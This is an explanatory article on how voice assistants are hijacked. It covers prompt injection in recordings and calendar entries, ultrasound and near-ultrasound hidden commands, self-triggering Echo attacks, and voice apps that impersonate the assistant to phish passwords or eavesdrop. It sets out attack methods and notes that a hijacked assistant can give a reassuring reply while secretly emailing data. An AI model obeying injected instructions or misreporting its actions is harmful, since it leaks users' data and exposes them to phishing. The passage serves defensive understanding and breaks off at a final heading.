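# Security risks of voice interfaces to AI assistants: leaked data, malicious links and user trust

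## How a voice assistant works and how it can be hijacked

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests, answers aloud and may act on the user's behalf. Examples include Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini Live and the voice mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Early versions mostly matched a request to one of a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer. Current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. Many can access their users' messages, calendars and accounts.

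Hijacking a voice assistant means making it follow a third party's instructions while it appears to serve its user. A hijacked assistant may give false answers, pass on a harmful link or send out personal data, and the user may hear nothing unusual. How an attack works depends on how the assistant processes sound and what else it can access.

### From the microphone to the reply

Suppose a colleague sends the user a recording of a meeting, and the user tells the assistant, "Summarise this recording and tell me what is on my calendar."

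The user starts the exchange by saying a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri" or pressing a button. The microphone turns the user's speech into a long series of numbers. In the older and still common design, a speech recogniser converts those numbers into a written transcript, and it does the same with the recording. A language model then reads both transcripts, along with standing instructions from the developer and a list of available tools. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as sending email, reading a calendar or opening a web address. To read the calendar, the model writes a short structured line that names the calendar tool and the dates required. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the entries as text for the model to read. Finally, the model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech component converts it to speech.

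By this point the model has taken in words from several people. The user supplied one sentence, the people at the meeting supplied the recording, and anyone who has sent the user an invitation may have supplied part of the calendar. The user wanted the assistant to report what the other people said or wrote without obeying any instructions in it.

### Transcripts and direct audio

A two-stage assistant uses a recogniser to write a transcript and a language model to read it. An audio language model takes sound directly as input, without a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of doing this. Some models convert sound into numerical features and map those into the same space they use to represent text. Others match each short stretch of sound to the nearest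 entry in a fixed codebook of audio units, then process those units much like words. A few combine the two methods.

A transcript leaves out how the speaker said the words, including the rhythm, melody, emotion and emphasis. It can also get the words wrong, and the language model can't check them against the audio. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser working in noise transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the two-stage system then predicted the wrong action on the wrong object. The audio language model in the same comparison often recovered the meaning from the sound, though it also made mistakes, such as replacing "rap" with "rock".

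How much audio language models use the extra information is less clear. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared several of them with two-stage systems built on the same language model, so that any difference would come from the handling of sound. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its two-stage counterpart. When both put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also examined the internal activity of two models and found transcript words forming in both. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the strongest two-stage system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.

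By contrast, in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), an audio language model beat a closely matched two-stage system at every noise level, and its lead grew as the noise got worse, but the comparison covered only one such model. *AzeroS* (2026) reports that audio models did better than two-stage systems on a benchmark that includes emotion and other qualities of the voice, but most did worse on a general benchmark for voice assistants. Neither design is clearly more accurate, and developers use both.

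The more important difference for security is that the language model in a two-stage system receives only a transcript of the recording, which a developer can store or screen before the model acts. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design, which it calls a "chained" pipeline, to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages. An audio language model provides no transcript to check unless someone adds that step. Instructions spoken in the recording can still reach the language model of a two-stage system, because a good recogniser will transcribe them accurately and pass them on.

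Some products mix the designs. OpenAI introduced GPT-Live in July 2026, and it now powers ChatGPT's voice mode. It talks with the user, listening and speaking at the same time, and passes web searches and harder questions to a separate model that works in the background.

### What the assistants can reach

Consumer assistants gained much more access to users' data and apps during 2026. In June, Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri that searches a user's messages, emails and photos, drafts email, and takes actions across apps. It arrived with iOS 27 in mid-September (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). In *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, Joshi (2026) writes that Google's Gemini Live can search, summarise, archive and delete Gmail messages by voice, and can hand over jobs that continue for days or weeks while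 the user is not using the app. Joshi, who directs the product, also says 63% of Gemini's users talk to it out loud.

Amazon's Alexa+ books restaurant tables, orders food and shopping, and adds events to a calendar from emails that the user forwards to it. In an announcement updated in July 2026, Amazon (2025) also describes Alexa+ finding a repair service on the web, logging in and arranging the visit, with "no need to supervise or intervene". But in *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*, Amazon tells users to review an email draft and confirm it before it is sent. When an assistant asks for confirmation before acting, the user has one of their few chances to catch a hijacked assistant.

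An assistant that only talks can mislead its user, and one with tools can also take actions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* is a December 2025 post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes as David C. It says developers should estimate the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

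The combination of tools matters as well as the number. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from people the user has no reason to trust, and some way of sending information out. He argues that removing any one of these prevents data theft. In the request about the meeting, the calendar is the private data and the recording is the untrusted content. If the assistant can also send email, it can send the calendar data out. Even without email, it may still be able to leak the data by opening a web address, which can carry data to whoever runs the site. Willison adds that the rule covers only theft. An assistant that can delete messages or place orders can do harm without leaking anything.

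### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hijacks an assistant by placing instructions in material it processes, such as a recording or a message. Willison coined the term in September 2022 but did not discover the weakness. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows the line instead of assessing it as part of the CV. The candidate does not need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

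A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although people often use the two words interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model misbehave, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a story. The user controls everything the model receives and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone else. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party. In their AudioHijack experiments, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a recording but can neither see nor control what the user asks about it. Their terms differ slightly from Willison's, because they class a jailbreak as "direct" prompt injection and the third-party kind as "indirect".

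Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive content, and a jailbreak has to get past that training. An injected instruction often doesn't have to, because sending an email is a normal thing for an assistant to do and the message need not contain anything offensive or illegal. Chen and colleagues point out that a hijacked response can comply with every safety policy and still harm the user.

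### Why the model follows the wrong instructions

Telling the model which words are the user's and which are only material to process may not be enough to prevent hijacking. Software engineers solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving marked gaps for the visitor's input, so the database engine never treats that input as a command.

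David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the gap. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one from everything that came before. Developers label parts of the sequence, such as the user's request or a tool's output, and train models to give some labels more authority than others. But the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and the model follows them only to the extent that it learned to in training. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can eliminate SQL injection.

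In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report experiments that suggest how the habit fails. They built classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source it attributes a piece of text to. Style outweighed the label, so text phrased like a user's request registered as the user's even when it was labelled as the output of a tool. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out private data, the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

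Ye and colleagues worked with text, so their figures do not apply directly to voice. Speech may make the problem harder. A typed request and an attached document arrive separately, so a developer can label each. Chen and colleagues note that the audio in a spoken conversation may contain the user's instruction, the material to work on, or both at once. For example, a user who holds a phone up to a loudspeaker and asks "what is this about?" puts the request and the material into a single audio stream.

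### Three kinds of harm

The simplest result of a hijack is a false answer. For example, if the people in a recorded meeting postponed a purchase, the hijacked assistant might tell the user that they approved it. This does damage only if the user believes the answer and acts on it.

An attack that uses a harmful link requires a little more action from the user. The assistant ends its summary by offering a web address for the meeting slides, but the address leads to a copy of the company's login page. This is phishing, which means deceiving a person into opening a harmful link or giving up a password or other data. The attacker has an advantage here because the link comes from the user's own assistant instead of a stranger's email.

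A hijacked assistant may leak data without any further action from the user. For example, it reads the calendar, as requested, and then also emails the entries to the attacker. Chen and colleagues tested this sequence of tool calls. It is a different privacy problem when the companies that run assistants record and keep users' speech. Apple promises that nobody stores or can see the personal data in requests to its cloud, which addresses that problem but not hijacking.

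### Perceiving the attack and noticing the result

Whether a user can protect themselves turns on two separate questions: can the user perceive the attack, and can the user notice its result?

Anyone who plays a recording can hear an instruction spoken in the middle of it. But people usually ask for a summary so that they do not have to listen, so no one may hear the attack. Adversarial audio is a recording altered by calculation so that a model responds to something people do not hear even when they play the recording. A written instruction in a calendar invitation falls somewhere between the two, since it is visible on a screen, but a person using a voice assistant may not be looking at it.

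Whether users can hear an attack does not determine whether they will notice its result. An inaudible attack can make the assistant suddenly refuse to discuss the recording, which is obvious to the user, while a loud one can cause an email to be sent unseen when the user is out of the room. Users hear a false answer in full but need another source of information to know that it is wrong. They may miss a link if the text-to-speech component skips web addresses and they never look at the screen.

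The spoken reply is also poor evidence of what the assistant has done. In the meeting example, the same model chooses the tools and writes the reply, so an attacker who controls the choice of tools may well control the reply too. The user could then hear a pleasant summary while the assistant sends the email. Even without an attacker, the reply can differ from what the assistant did. OpenAI advises developers testing a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and then check separately that the right appointment was saved. Someone using a smart speaker at home is unlikely to make that second check.

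## Commands from a loudspeaker, audible and inaudible

A voice assistant that responds to any voice will also respond to a recorded one. An attacker who can play a command through a nearby loudspeaker may be able to hijack the assistant without touching it or breaking into the user's account.

### The Burger King advert

On 12 April 2017 Burger King released a 15-second television advert for its Whopper. An actor said he did not have time to explain the ingredients, then said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" "OK Google" is a wake phrase for Google's assistant. IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* reports that Google Home speakers within earshot of a television, and Android phones with voice search switched on, responded as if their owners had asked the question and read out text from Wikipedia's entry on the Whopper.

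Burger King had also prepared the answer that devices would read out. According to Fortune (2017), the company had recently replaced the text of the burger's Wikipedia entry with advertising copy. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other people soon rewrote the entry. Some versions listed "rat and toenail clippings" or a "medium-sized child" among the ingredients. Android Authority (2017) found edits that called the burger "cancer-causing" and "a chocolate candy", and Fox News mentions one that added cyanide as a topping. Devices could have read these lines out while they were in the entry, but it is less certain which ones people heard at home.

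Google had no part in the advert and disabled the prompt within about three hours of its first showing, according to Fox News. It apparently did so by registering the sound of the advert, because a live person who asked the same question still got the Wikipedia answer. Android Authority notes that Google used this technique to stop its own commercials from setting off its speakers. Wikipedia restored the entry and locked it. Fortune reports that Burger King then got around Google's block by broadcasting slightly different versions of the advert.

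Burger King asked the speakers a question in their owners' place, and the Wikipedia editors changed the answer. The editors had no connection with Burger King and no access to anyone's television or speaker. They only had to put a false sentence in the entry, without any hidden instructions.

The damage was small because the question was harmless and everyone in the room could hear both the question and the reply. Google responded by blocking particular recordings, but the speakers would still accept a question from any other voice on television.

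### An Echo that took commands from its own speaker

The advert needed a television near the device, but an Amazon Echo could provide the loudspeaker itself. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) found that an Echo, which keeps listening while it plays audio, would act on a wake word and command in that audio.

The researchers describe two ways to get the audio onto the device. In the first, an attacker who was briefly in the room could pair a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and then reconnect days later from nearby. In the second, the attacker broadcast commands through an internet radio station, possibly to many Echos at once. This required tricking the owner into opening a malicious voice app that played the station, and Amazon offered radio apps of this kind only in the United States. The researchers took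 their measurements over Bluetooth on a third-generation Echo Dot and confirmed that the fourth generation had the same weakness.

At first the attack handled only short commands well. The Echo turned down whatever it was playing as soon as it recognised the wake word, so the rest of a long command became too quiet to understand. Attempts to dial a full phone number always failed. The researchers then found a second flaw that kept the volume up. With the best synthetic voice and objects near the Echo to reflect the sound, dialling now worked in more than nine out of ten attempts.

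The researchers used their own accounts and phone numbers to test several actions that could harm an Echo's owner. The table shows the number of trials in which the Echo carried out each action.

| Action | Successful trials | Did the Echo ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a number the attacker chose | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5, including one wrong item | Yes |
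| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

The assistant's request for confirmation did not stop the attack, because the attacker could play a recorded "yes" a few seconds after the command. A spoken confirmation protects the user only if the assistant can verify that it came from that person.

The phone call was potentially the most intrusive of these actions because it let the attacker listen to the room through the Echo. A green light shows that a call is in progress, but in a survey of 18 Echo owners, only 27% knew what the light meant. Two-thirds of the owners never switched off the microphone, and more than half kept the Echo in a crowded spot, where the attack worked best.

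Esposito and colleagues also took an Echo into three households to test what people would notice. Everyone in the same room heard the commands. So did everyone in the next room, though one person behind a closed door mistook the sound for someone talking outside and could not make out the words. Nobody two or more rooms away could make out the command or the reply. An attacker would therefore have to wait until the owner was out or asleep. After pairing with the Echo, the researchers successfully sent commands from outside all three homes, through one or two walls.

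They also connected to the Echo over Bluetooth while people were near it. The device announced the connection aloud. About half of the participants worked out what had happened, but none of them thought it was malicious. One person asked Alexa whether it was connected to anything, but its answers did not reveal the Bluetooth link.

In another test, participants spoke to a voice app posing as Alexa. The app passed their requests to the real service and read back the replies, which gave the researchers a copy of all 41 requests. Everyone noticed that the answers were slow and sometimes wrong, and attributed this to a bug. One person saw a light blinking and restarted the device to be safe. The rest carried on until the researchers ended the session.

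The household results probably overstate how easily people would be fooled, though it is unclear by how much. The Echo belonged to the researchers, who had told participants it was there for usability tests, so participants could attribute anything odd to the tests. But several participants said their own Alexa often gave strange replies too. If ordinary faults are that common, a strange reply is only weak evidence of an attack.

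The researchers reported the problems to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. Alexa normally closes a voice app when the user says nothing for eight seconds, but the researchers had kept theirs open for more than an hour by filling its replies with silence. In a later public statement, which the security news site Threatpost printed in full, Amazon said it had fixed the "remote self-wake issue" that these silences caused and that it monitored published apps for similar behaviour. The fix it described is narrower than the research might seem to call for. The security company Trend Micro says Amazon also fixed the internet radio route.

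Amazon's statement does not mention Bluetooth, although the official description of the vulnerability, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2022-25809*, does. Threatpost nevertheless reports that Amazon patched the self-command flaw as a whole. The Bluetooth route suits someone who already has access to the home. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost that people in domestic violence situations were most at risk.

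### How a microphone picks up a command nobody can hear

The main weakness of *Alexa versus Alexa* was that people nearby could hear it. Esposito and colleagues tried to solve this with adversarial audio hidden in songs, but even at the best setting only 2% of the samples made the Echo carry out a complete command. Other researchers had already hidden speech by moving it to a pitch above human hearing. AudioHijack, a later attack, alters recordings instead of using ultrasound.

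People can hear sounds up to about 20 kilohertz (kHz), or 20,000 vibrations a second, and most adults lose the top part of that range. To hide a command, an attacker plays a tone above that limit and varies its strength to follow the waveform of the speech. A listener hears nothing because all the sound in the air is too high to hear.

If a microphone responded in exact proportion to the sound reaching it, the attack would fail. The microphone would pass on only the high frequencies, and the device would then filter them out, since it has no use for anything above 20 kHz. But real microphones and their amplifiers are slightly non-linear. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the response with a simple formula:

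output = A × input + B × input²

Here A and B are fixed numbers for a given microphone. The second term is an unwanted distortion that makes the attack possible. If *m* is the speech and *c* is the high tone, the sound that reaches the microphone is (1 + *m*) × *c*, and the second term is B × (1 + *m*)² × *c*².

The tone *c* swings equally far above and below zero, so on average it cancels out. Its square is never negative, however, and averages one half. Apart from some components at around twice the pitch of the tone, the squared term therefore leaves this behind:

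½B × (1 + 2*m* + *m*²) = ½B + B*m* + ½B*m*²

The middle part, B*m*, is a copy of the original speech at its normal pitch. The first part is a constant and makes no sound, while the last adds some distortion. The filter removes the high frequencies as usual, but the speech has already reappeared in the microphone and amplifier, so it passes through the filter like any other speech.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether two common types of microphone would recover an audible sound carried by ultrasound. They used a 20 kHz tone to carry a 2 kHz one and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both. They then tried the spoken word "Hey". The version a phone recovered from ultrasound was more distorted than a recording of ordinary playback, but still within the range that speech recognisers usually accept.

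### From laboratory equipment to the user's own loudspeaker

*DolphinAttack* tested the method on 16 kinds of device, including phones, a smartwatch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. The researchers used silent commands to start a FaceTime call, switch a phone to airplane mode and change the car's navigation. They point out that an attacker could also open a malicious website, send messages in the owner's name, or dim the screen and lower the volume to hide the attack.

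Most of these tests required laboratory equipment: a signal generator, an amplifier and a loudspeaker made for ultrasound. The team also built a portable version from a Samsung phone and less than $3 worth of extra parts, so cost would not deter many attackers.

Distance was a bigger obstacle. In an office, the laboratory equipment could command an iPhone 4s from 175 centimetres and an Echo from 165, but the much newer iPhone 7 Plus responded only within 18. The attack worked worst on the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke at two centimetres but did not recognise the command. An attacker would have to walk close to the victim or leave a speaker near the device. Siri also checked that the wake phrase was in the owner's voice, a safeguard the Echo lacked.

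*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a separate study from the same month, reported an attack that worked at longer distances. It succeeded every time against an Android phone three metres away and 80% of the time against an Echo at two metres. The two papers used different equipment and devices, so the difference in their results is weak evidence of which method was better. Both attacks required someone to bring a source of ultrasound into the room.

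*Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) used loudspeakers that the victim already owned. Ordinary speakers cannot play the high ultrasound used in *DolphinAttack*, but many can play sounds just below or around the upper limit of human hearing. The usual way of putting speech on a high tone takes up too wide a band to fit there, so part of the signal would be audible. The researchers sent only half of that band, which was enough for the microphone to recreate the speech.

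An attacker could now reach the victim over the internet. In the University of Texas at San Antonio's press release *Uncovering the unheard* (2023), Guenevere Chen, one of the researchers, gives the example of a YouTube video playing on a smart television. The viewer hears the normal soundtrack while the television plays a command for a phone in the room. A participant in a Zoom call could do the same to a phone lying next to someone else's computer.

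According to Xia and colleagues, commands played through televisions, laptops and car speakers worked from further away than those played through phones, whose small speakers had only a short range. The sound also had to be loud enough for the microphone to pick up, which is why Chen recommends earphones, which are normally too quiet.

NUIT could also make a device attack itself, as in *Alexa versus Alexa*, but this was harder because the whole command had to fit into 0.77 seconds, before the assistant reacted. More devices were vulnerable when the sound came from a separate speaker.

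The assistant's reply could still alert the owner to the attack. Xia and colleagues could silence the reply only on Siri, because an iPhone has separate volume controls for Siri's voice and for media. An attacker could turn the voice down and leave the video at full volume, so the owner would hear nothing unusual. But attacking Siri took more preparation, because it was the only assistant among the 17 devices tested that required a copy of the owner's voice. UTSA reports that the others responded to any voice, including a robotic one.

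### Can people hear the signal?

NUIT uses lower frequencies that ordinary speakers can play, but these are also closer to what people can hear. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young children can hear the NUIT signal. A more recent study tested adults directly.

In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used near-ultrasound from an ordinary loudspeaker to deliver long spoken jailbreaks to language models without people nearby hearing them. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly carried short commands. Language models can act on much longer instructions, so an attacker who can transmit whole paragraphs has more options.

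When the researchers moved the loudspeaker from one metre to four, the score for how often Grok-4 complied instead of refusing fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. They say the same channel could carry other kinds of instruction, but they tested only jailbreaks. They themselves recorded the sound and passed it to the models, and did not test whether it could wake the assistant on someone's phone or get it to use a tool.

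For the listening test, the team recruited 32 people aged 21 to 63 and seated each about one metre from a loudspeaker. The test used five background sounds: a quiet room, an office, a restaurant, a park and a street. For each background, participants heard one sample with the hidden signal and one without, labelled A and B. They then heard an unlabelled sample and had to say which of the two it matched. Someone who could not hear the signal would be right half the time by guessing.

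| Background | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quiet room | 52.1% |
| Office | 47.5% |
| Restaurant | 48.3% |
| Park | 52.5% |
| Street | 49.2% |

All of these results were consistent with guessing. Participants also rated how similar the two samples sounded, with 5 meaning indistinguishable. The average was at least 4.92 for every background and 4.995 in the quiet room, where a faint sound should be easiest to notice.

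The listeners were paying attention, knew there might be a difference, and had a clean sample for comparison. Someone watching a video at home has none of these advantages. If attentive adults could not pick out the signal at one metre, a distracted adult is unlikely to do better with the same loudspeaker at the same volume.

A result near chance does not prove that the signal is inaudible, however. The study's statistics imply a margin of error of about seven percentage points or more for each background, so a slight ability to hear the signal could have gone undetected. One person who heard the signal every time would also barely change the group's score, which would be only about 51.6% if the other 31 guessed. The similarity ratings make this unlikely for these 32 people, because one participant who heard an obvious difference would have pulled the average rating below 4.92. But nobody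 in the study was under 21, and children and teenagers are the most likely to hear such high sounds.

The result also applies only to one playback set-up. A cheaper speaker, or one turned up too far, might add distortion that people can hear. The test covered only the incoming signal, not whether users would notice what the assistant did next.

### Filters that remove the evidence

A device might be able to detect a command that people can't hear. Speech that a microphone has recreated from near-ultrasound should come with a matching high-frequency signal, unlike ordinary speech. Xia and colleagues proposed a software defence that looks for this match.

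Ling and colleagues found that many devices may not keep the information such a detector needs. They recorded their signal on two phones and a standalone microphone. The Redmi Note 12 preserved the high frequencies, so the check could work there in principle. The iPhone 14 Pro and the Hikvision microphone filtered them out before the recording reached any software. Three devices are too few to show how common this filtering is, but they do show that an app developer cannot count on having the high frequencies.

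The filtering did not protect either device. The attack scored 0.78 for compliance on both the iPhone and the Hikvision microphone, compared with 0.68 on the Redmi, which did no such filtering. This fits the explanation in *DolphinAttack* that the speech reappears before the sound reaches the filter, which then removes the signs of the attack but leaves the command. A detector on such a device would have to examine the sound before it is filtered, so the manufacturer would probably have to build it in.

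## Voice apps that pretended to be the assistant

Commands from a loudspeaker worked because the assistant could not tell who was speaking to it. Smart speaker owners also had little to help them tell the assistant from a voice app, because Amazon and Google let outside developers publish apps that answered through the same speaker.

Amazon called its voice apps "skills" and Google called them "Actions". They told jokes, played rain sounds, ordered taxis and checked bank balances. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues counted 90,194 different skills across seven national stores in January 2020.

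### How an outside app reached the user

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who says, "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride." Amazon's computers transcribed the request, recognised the name of the app and sent the text to a server run by the taxi company Lyft. The server sent back a written reply, and Alexa read it aloud. Until April 2017 users had to enable an app before they could talk to it, but after that they only had to say its name.

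Amazon and Google could not inspect an app's code, because it ran on the developer's server. They reviewed the app before publication by talking to it, but the developer could change its replies afterwards.

### Names that sound alike

In skill squatting, an attacker gives an app a name that the assistant will confuse with a trusted one. Kumar and colleagues tested Alexa on recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers, playing each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of them correctly. It misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, and it usually made the same mistake each time. For example, it heard "coal" as "call" and "boil" as "Boyle".

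Attackers can exploit such regular errors. People have long registered misspelt web addresses to catch typing mistakes. Skill squatting works when the assistant mishears a name, so a user who says the right name clearly can still reach the wrong app.

To test this, the researchers used recordings from half of the speakers to find 27 pairs of confusable names and built an app for each name. They then played requests from the other half. The impostor opened at least once for 25 of the 27 names, and in more than half of the attempts for 18 of them. For "coal", "lung" and "sell", it opened every time. An app called "Louder" never worked, because Alexa took the word as an instruction to turn up the volume.

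Some errors depended on the speaker's accent. When people from the Mid-Atlantic region of the United States asked for "Fade", an app called "Feed" opened in 59% of attempts, compared with 15% for all speakers. An attacker could therefore target people from one region.

Kumar and colleagues ran these tests in Amazon's developer environment and published none of the apps. The rates might have been different in the public store, which had many more competing names. The store contained 381 pairs of confusable names, though the researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen them to deceive. For example, it had both "Phish Geek", an app about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek". One user of "Phish Geek" complained in a review that it gave facts about fish.

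*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019; a different team from *DolphinAttack*'s) showed that an impostor app could open in place of the real one even when the assistant heard the request correctly. Alexa chose the app whose name matched the longest part of the request. "Alexa, open Capital One please" would normally open the bank's app, but if someone had published an app called "Capital One Please", Alexa would open that instead. When the researchers asked Echo owners for examples of how they opened apps, half used "please" at least once.

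Researchers tested imitations of ten existing voice apps, each named by adding "please" to the original app's name. On Alexa, politely asking for the original opened the imitation in all ten cases. Google's assistant resisted this, but not when the researchers respelled the added word so that it sounded the same.

The team also published several harmless apps in the Alexa store with names similar to that of a popular sleep-sounds app. Over three weeks, 325 people opened the one called "sleep sounds please". They quit immediately an average of 0.61 times each, compared with 0.06 for users of a control app whose name resembled no other. Some also asked for sounds that only the popular app offered. This is better evidence than the laboratory tests because these were ordinary users who had apparently opened the wrong app.

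### Apps that pretended to hand over or close

Once a user had opened a malicious app, it could pretend to be another app, even if their names sounded nothing alike. Alexa and Google Assistant ran one app at a time and passed that app most of what the user said, including requests for a different one. If the user asked for their bank, the malicious app could pose as the bank's app and ask for their account details. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 device owners, and about a quarter had tried to open a second app from inside the first.

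Google had tried to make it clear when an app took over. Its assistant said "Sure, here is" and the name of the app, played a short sound, and spoke in a different accent from the apps. The researchers recorded the phrase and the sound and played them in their own app. Participants in the study did not detect the imitation.

An app could also pretend to close. Most people in the survey decided that an app had finished when it said goodbye or stopped talking, and 78% did not rely mainly on the device's light. A malicious app could say "Goodbye", play a silent recording and leave the microphone on. It could stay open for about three minutes on an Echo and six on a Google Home, or longer if someone in the room spoke.

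Even the command "stop" did not necessarily close an app on an Echo. Alexa passed the word to the app, which was supposed to shut itself down. "Exit" forced the app to close, but only 14% of the Alexa users in the survey said it, while 91% said "stop". The researchers' own apps in the Alexa store received 52 requests to switch to another app and 485 to stop, any of which a dishonest developer could have exploited.

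### Smart Spies

In October 2019 Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a hacking research group in Berlin, demonstrated these deceptions with apps that had passed both companies' reviews. SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019) describes two versions, one that asked for a password and one that eavesdropped.

For the first, the researchers submitted a harmless horoscope app and, once it was approved, changed its greeting, which did not trigger another review. The new greeting said that the app was not available in the user's country, so the user would naturally assume that it had closed. The app was still running, but its reply continued with characters that the text-to-speech component could not pronounce, so the speaker stayed silent. About a minute later, a voice like the assistant's announced a device update and asked the user to say their password. The speaker's service transcribed the answer and sent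 it to the app's developer.

The silence kept the app open and made the deception more convincing. After a minute of silence from the horoscope app, the user would probably think the request came from Amazon or Google. The later case of Gemini's unread links also involved silent output.

In the eavesdropping version, the app said goodbye when the user told it to stop, but kept listening. On an Echo, it listened for several more seconds and captured only sentences that began with a word the developer had chosen, such as "I". On a Google Home, the developer received a transcript of everything the device recognised until about 30 seconds passed without speech. The device also sent the app any new request that began with "OK Google", except "stop", so the app could pose as whichever app the user asked for next.

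SRLabs showed that approved apps could pretend to be the assistant, but did not measure how many people would say their password aloud. *SR Labs Demonstrates Phishing and Eavesdropping Attacks on Amazon Echo and Google* (2019), an article on the news site Voicebot, says there were no reported victims.

### How Amazon and Google changed their checks

Amazon had received earlier warnings. It began looking for empty recordings after Zhang and colleagues reported their findings in February 2018. That April, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated another eavesdropping app, and Amazon said its review would now catch silent prompts that kept the microphone open. SRLabs avoided that check by adding the silence after the review.

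Google responded to *Smart Spies* by reviewing all its voice apps, which took thousands of them offline for several days. Amazon blocked the researchers' app and stopped skills from asking for Amazon passwords, according to SC Media's *Malicious voice apps can turn Alexa and Google Home devices into spies*. AppleInsider reported that Amazon also told SRLabs the deception was "no longer possible for skills being submitted for certification".

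SRLabs tried again that December. The companies took its new apps down after several days, but approved them again when the researchers resubmitted them without changes. Karsten Nohl of SRLabs told Threatpost that Amazon had blocked the silent character used in the first demonstration, but dozens of others still worked. Amazon replied that its monitoring had caught all the new apps before SRLabs reported them. Both accounts can be true, but users could have opened the apps in the days before the companies removed them.

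Developers could still change an app after it was approved in 2021, when Lentzsch and colleagues published their study. Checking the developer's name would not necessarily have protected a user either. Lentzsch (2021) reports in slides about the work that the team published apps under the developer names Microsoft, Ring, Samsung and Withings, but failed when it tried to use Philips. The researchers found no substantial malicious use of skill squatting, however. In most of the deliberate cases they found, developers had copied the names of their own apps so that Alexa would open them more often.

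Amazon told Threatpost that it continually monitored published apps for malicious behaviour. Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, later confirmed that Amazon checked apps after publication, but found that it did so through periodic tests. When their own test apps changed behaviour, Amazon did not detect the changes. Google closed its platform for outside conversational apps in June 2023.

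### Who users thought was speaking

People cannot be suspicious of an outside developer if they do not know one is involved. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 students and online workers, about half of whom owned an Alexa device. When asked whether Amazon programmed everything Alexa said, 62.4% of respondents answered yes, as did 68.9% of Alexa owners.

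The researchers then played clips of Alexa's built-in functions and of apps by outside developers, including some the team had written. In one clip, a user gave his name to an outside app that told bedtime stories. In another, one of the team's apps pretended to set parental controls. A third was a fake system message that said the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and told the user to hold down a button, which would have reset the device. Before all but the first of these clips, the researchers explained that outsiders could write apps for Alexa.

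| Response | All participants | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Thought only Amazon learned the name in the bedtime story clip | 41.4% | 56.1% |
| Recognised a baseball scores app as an outsider's | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Recognised the fake parental controls as an outsider's | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Thought the fake Wi-Fi message was real | 88.6% | 92.7% |

The frequent users had owned a device for at least a year and used it several times a day. There were only 41 of them, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. But there is no sign that experience helped much, which makes sense if the apps sounded just like Alexa. Some participants said the Wi-Fi message was real because they had heard it before, although the researchers had made it up.

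Major and colleagues think the general public would do no better, since their participants were probably more familiar with technology than average. But the participants only judged recordings, so the survey did not test whether they would follow the instructions on their own devices.

Another fake message said something was wrong with the device and sent the user to Amazon's website for help. A malicious app could have given the address of a phishing site instead.

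### False information in published apps

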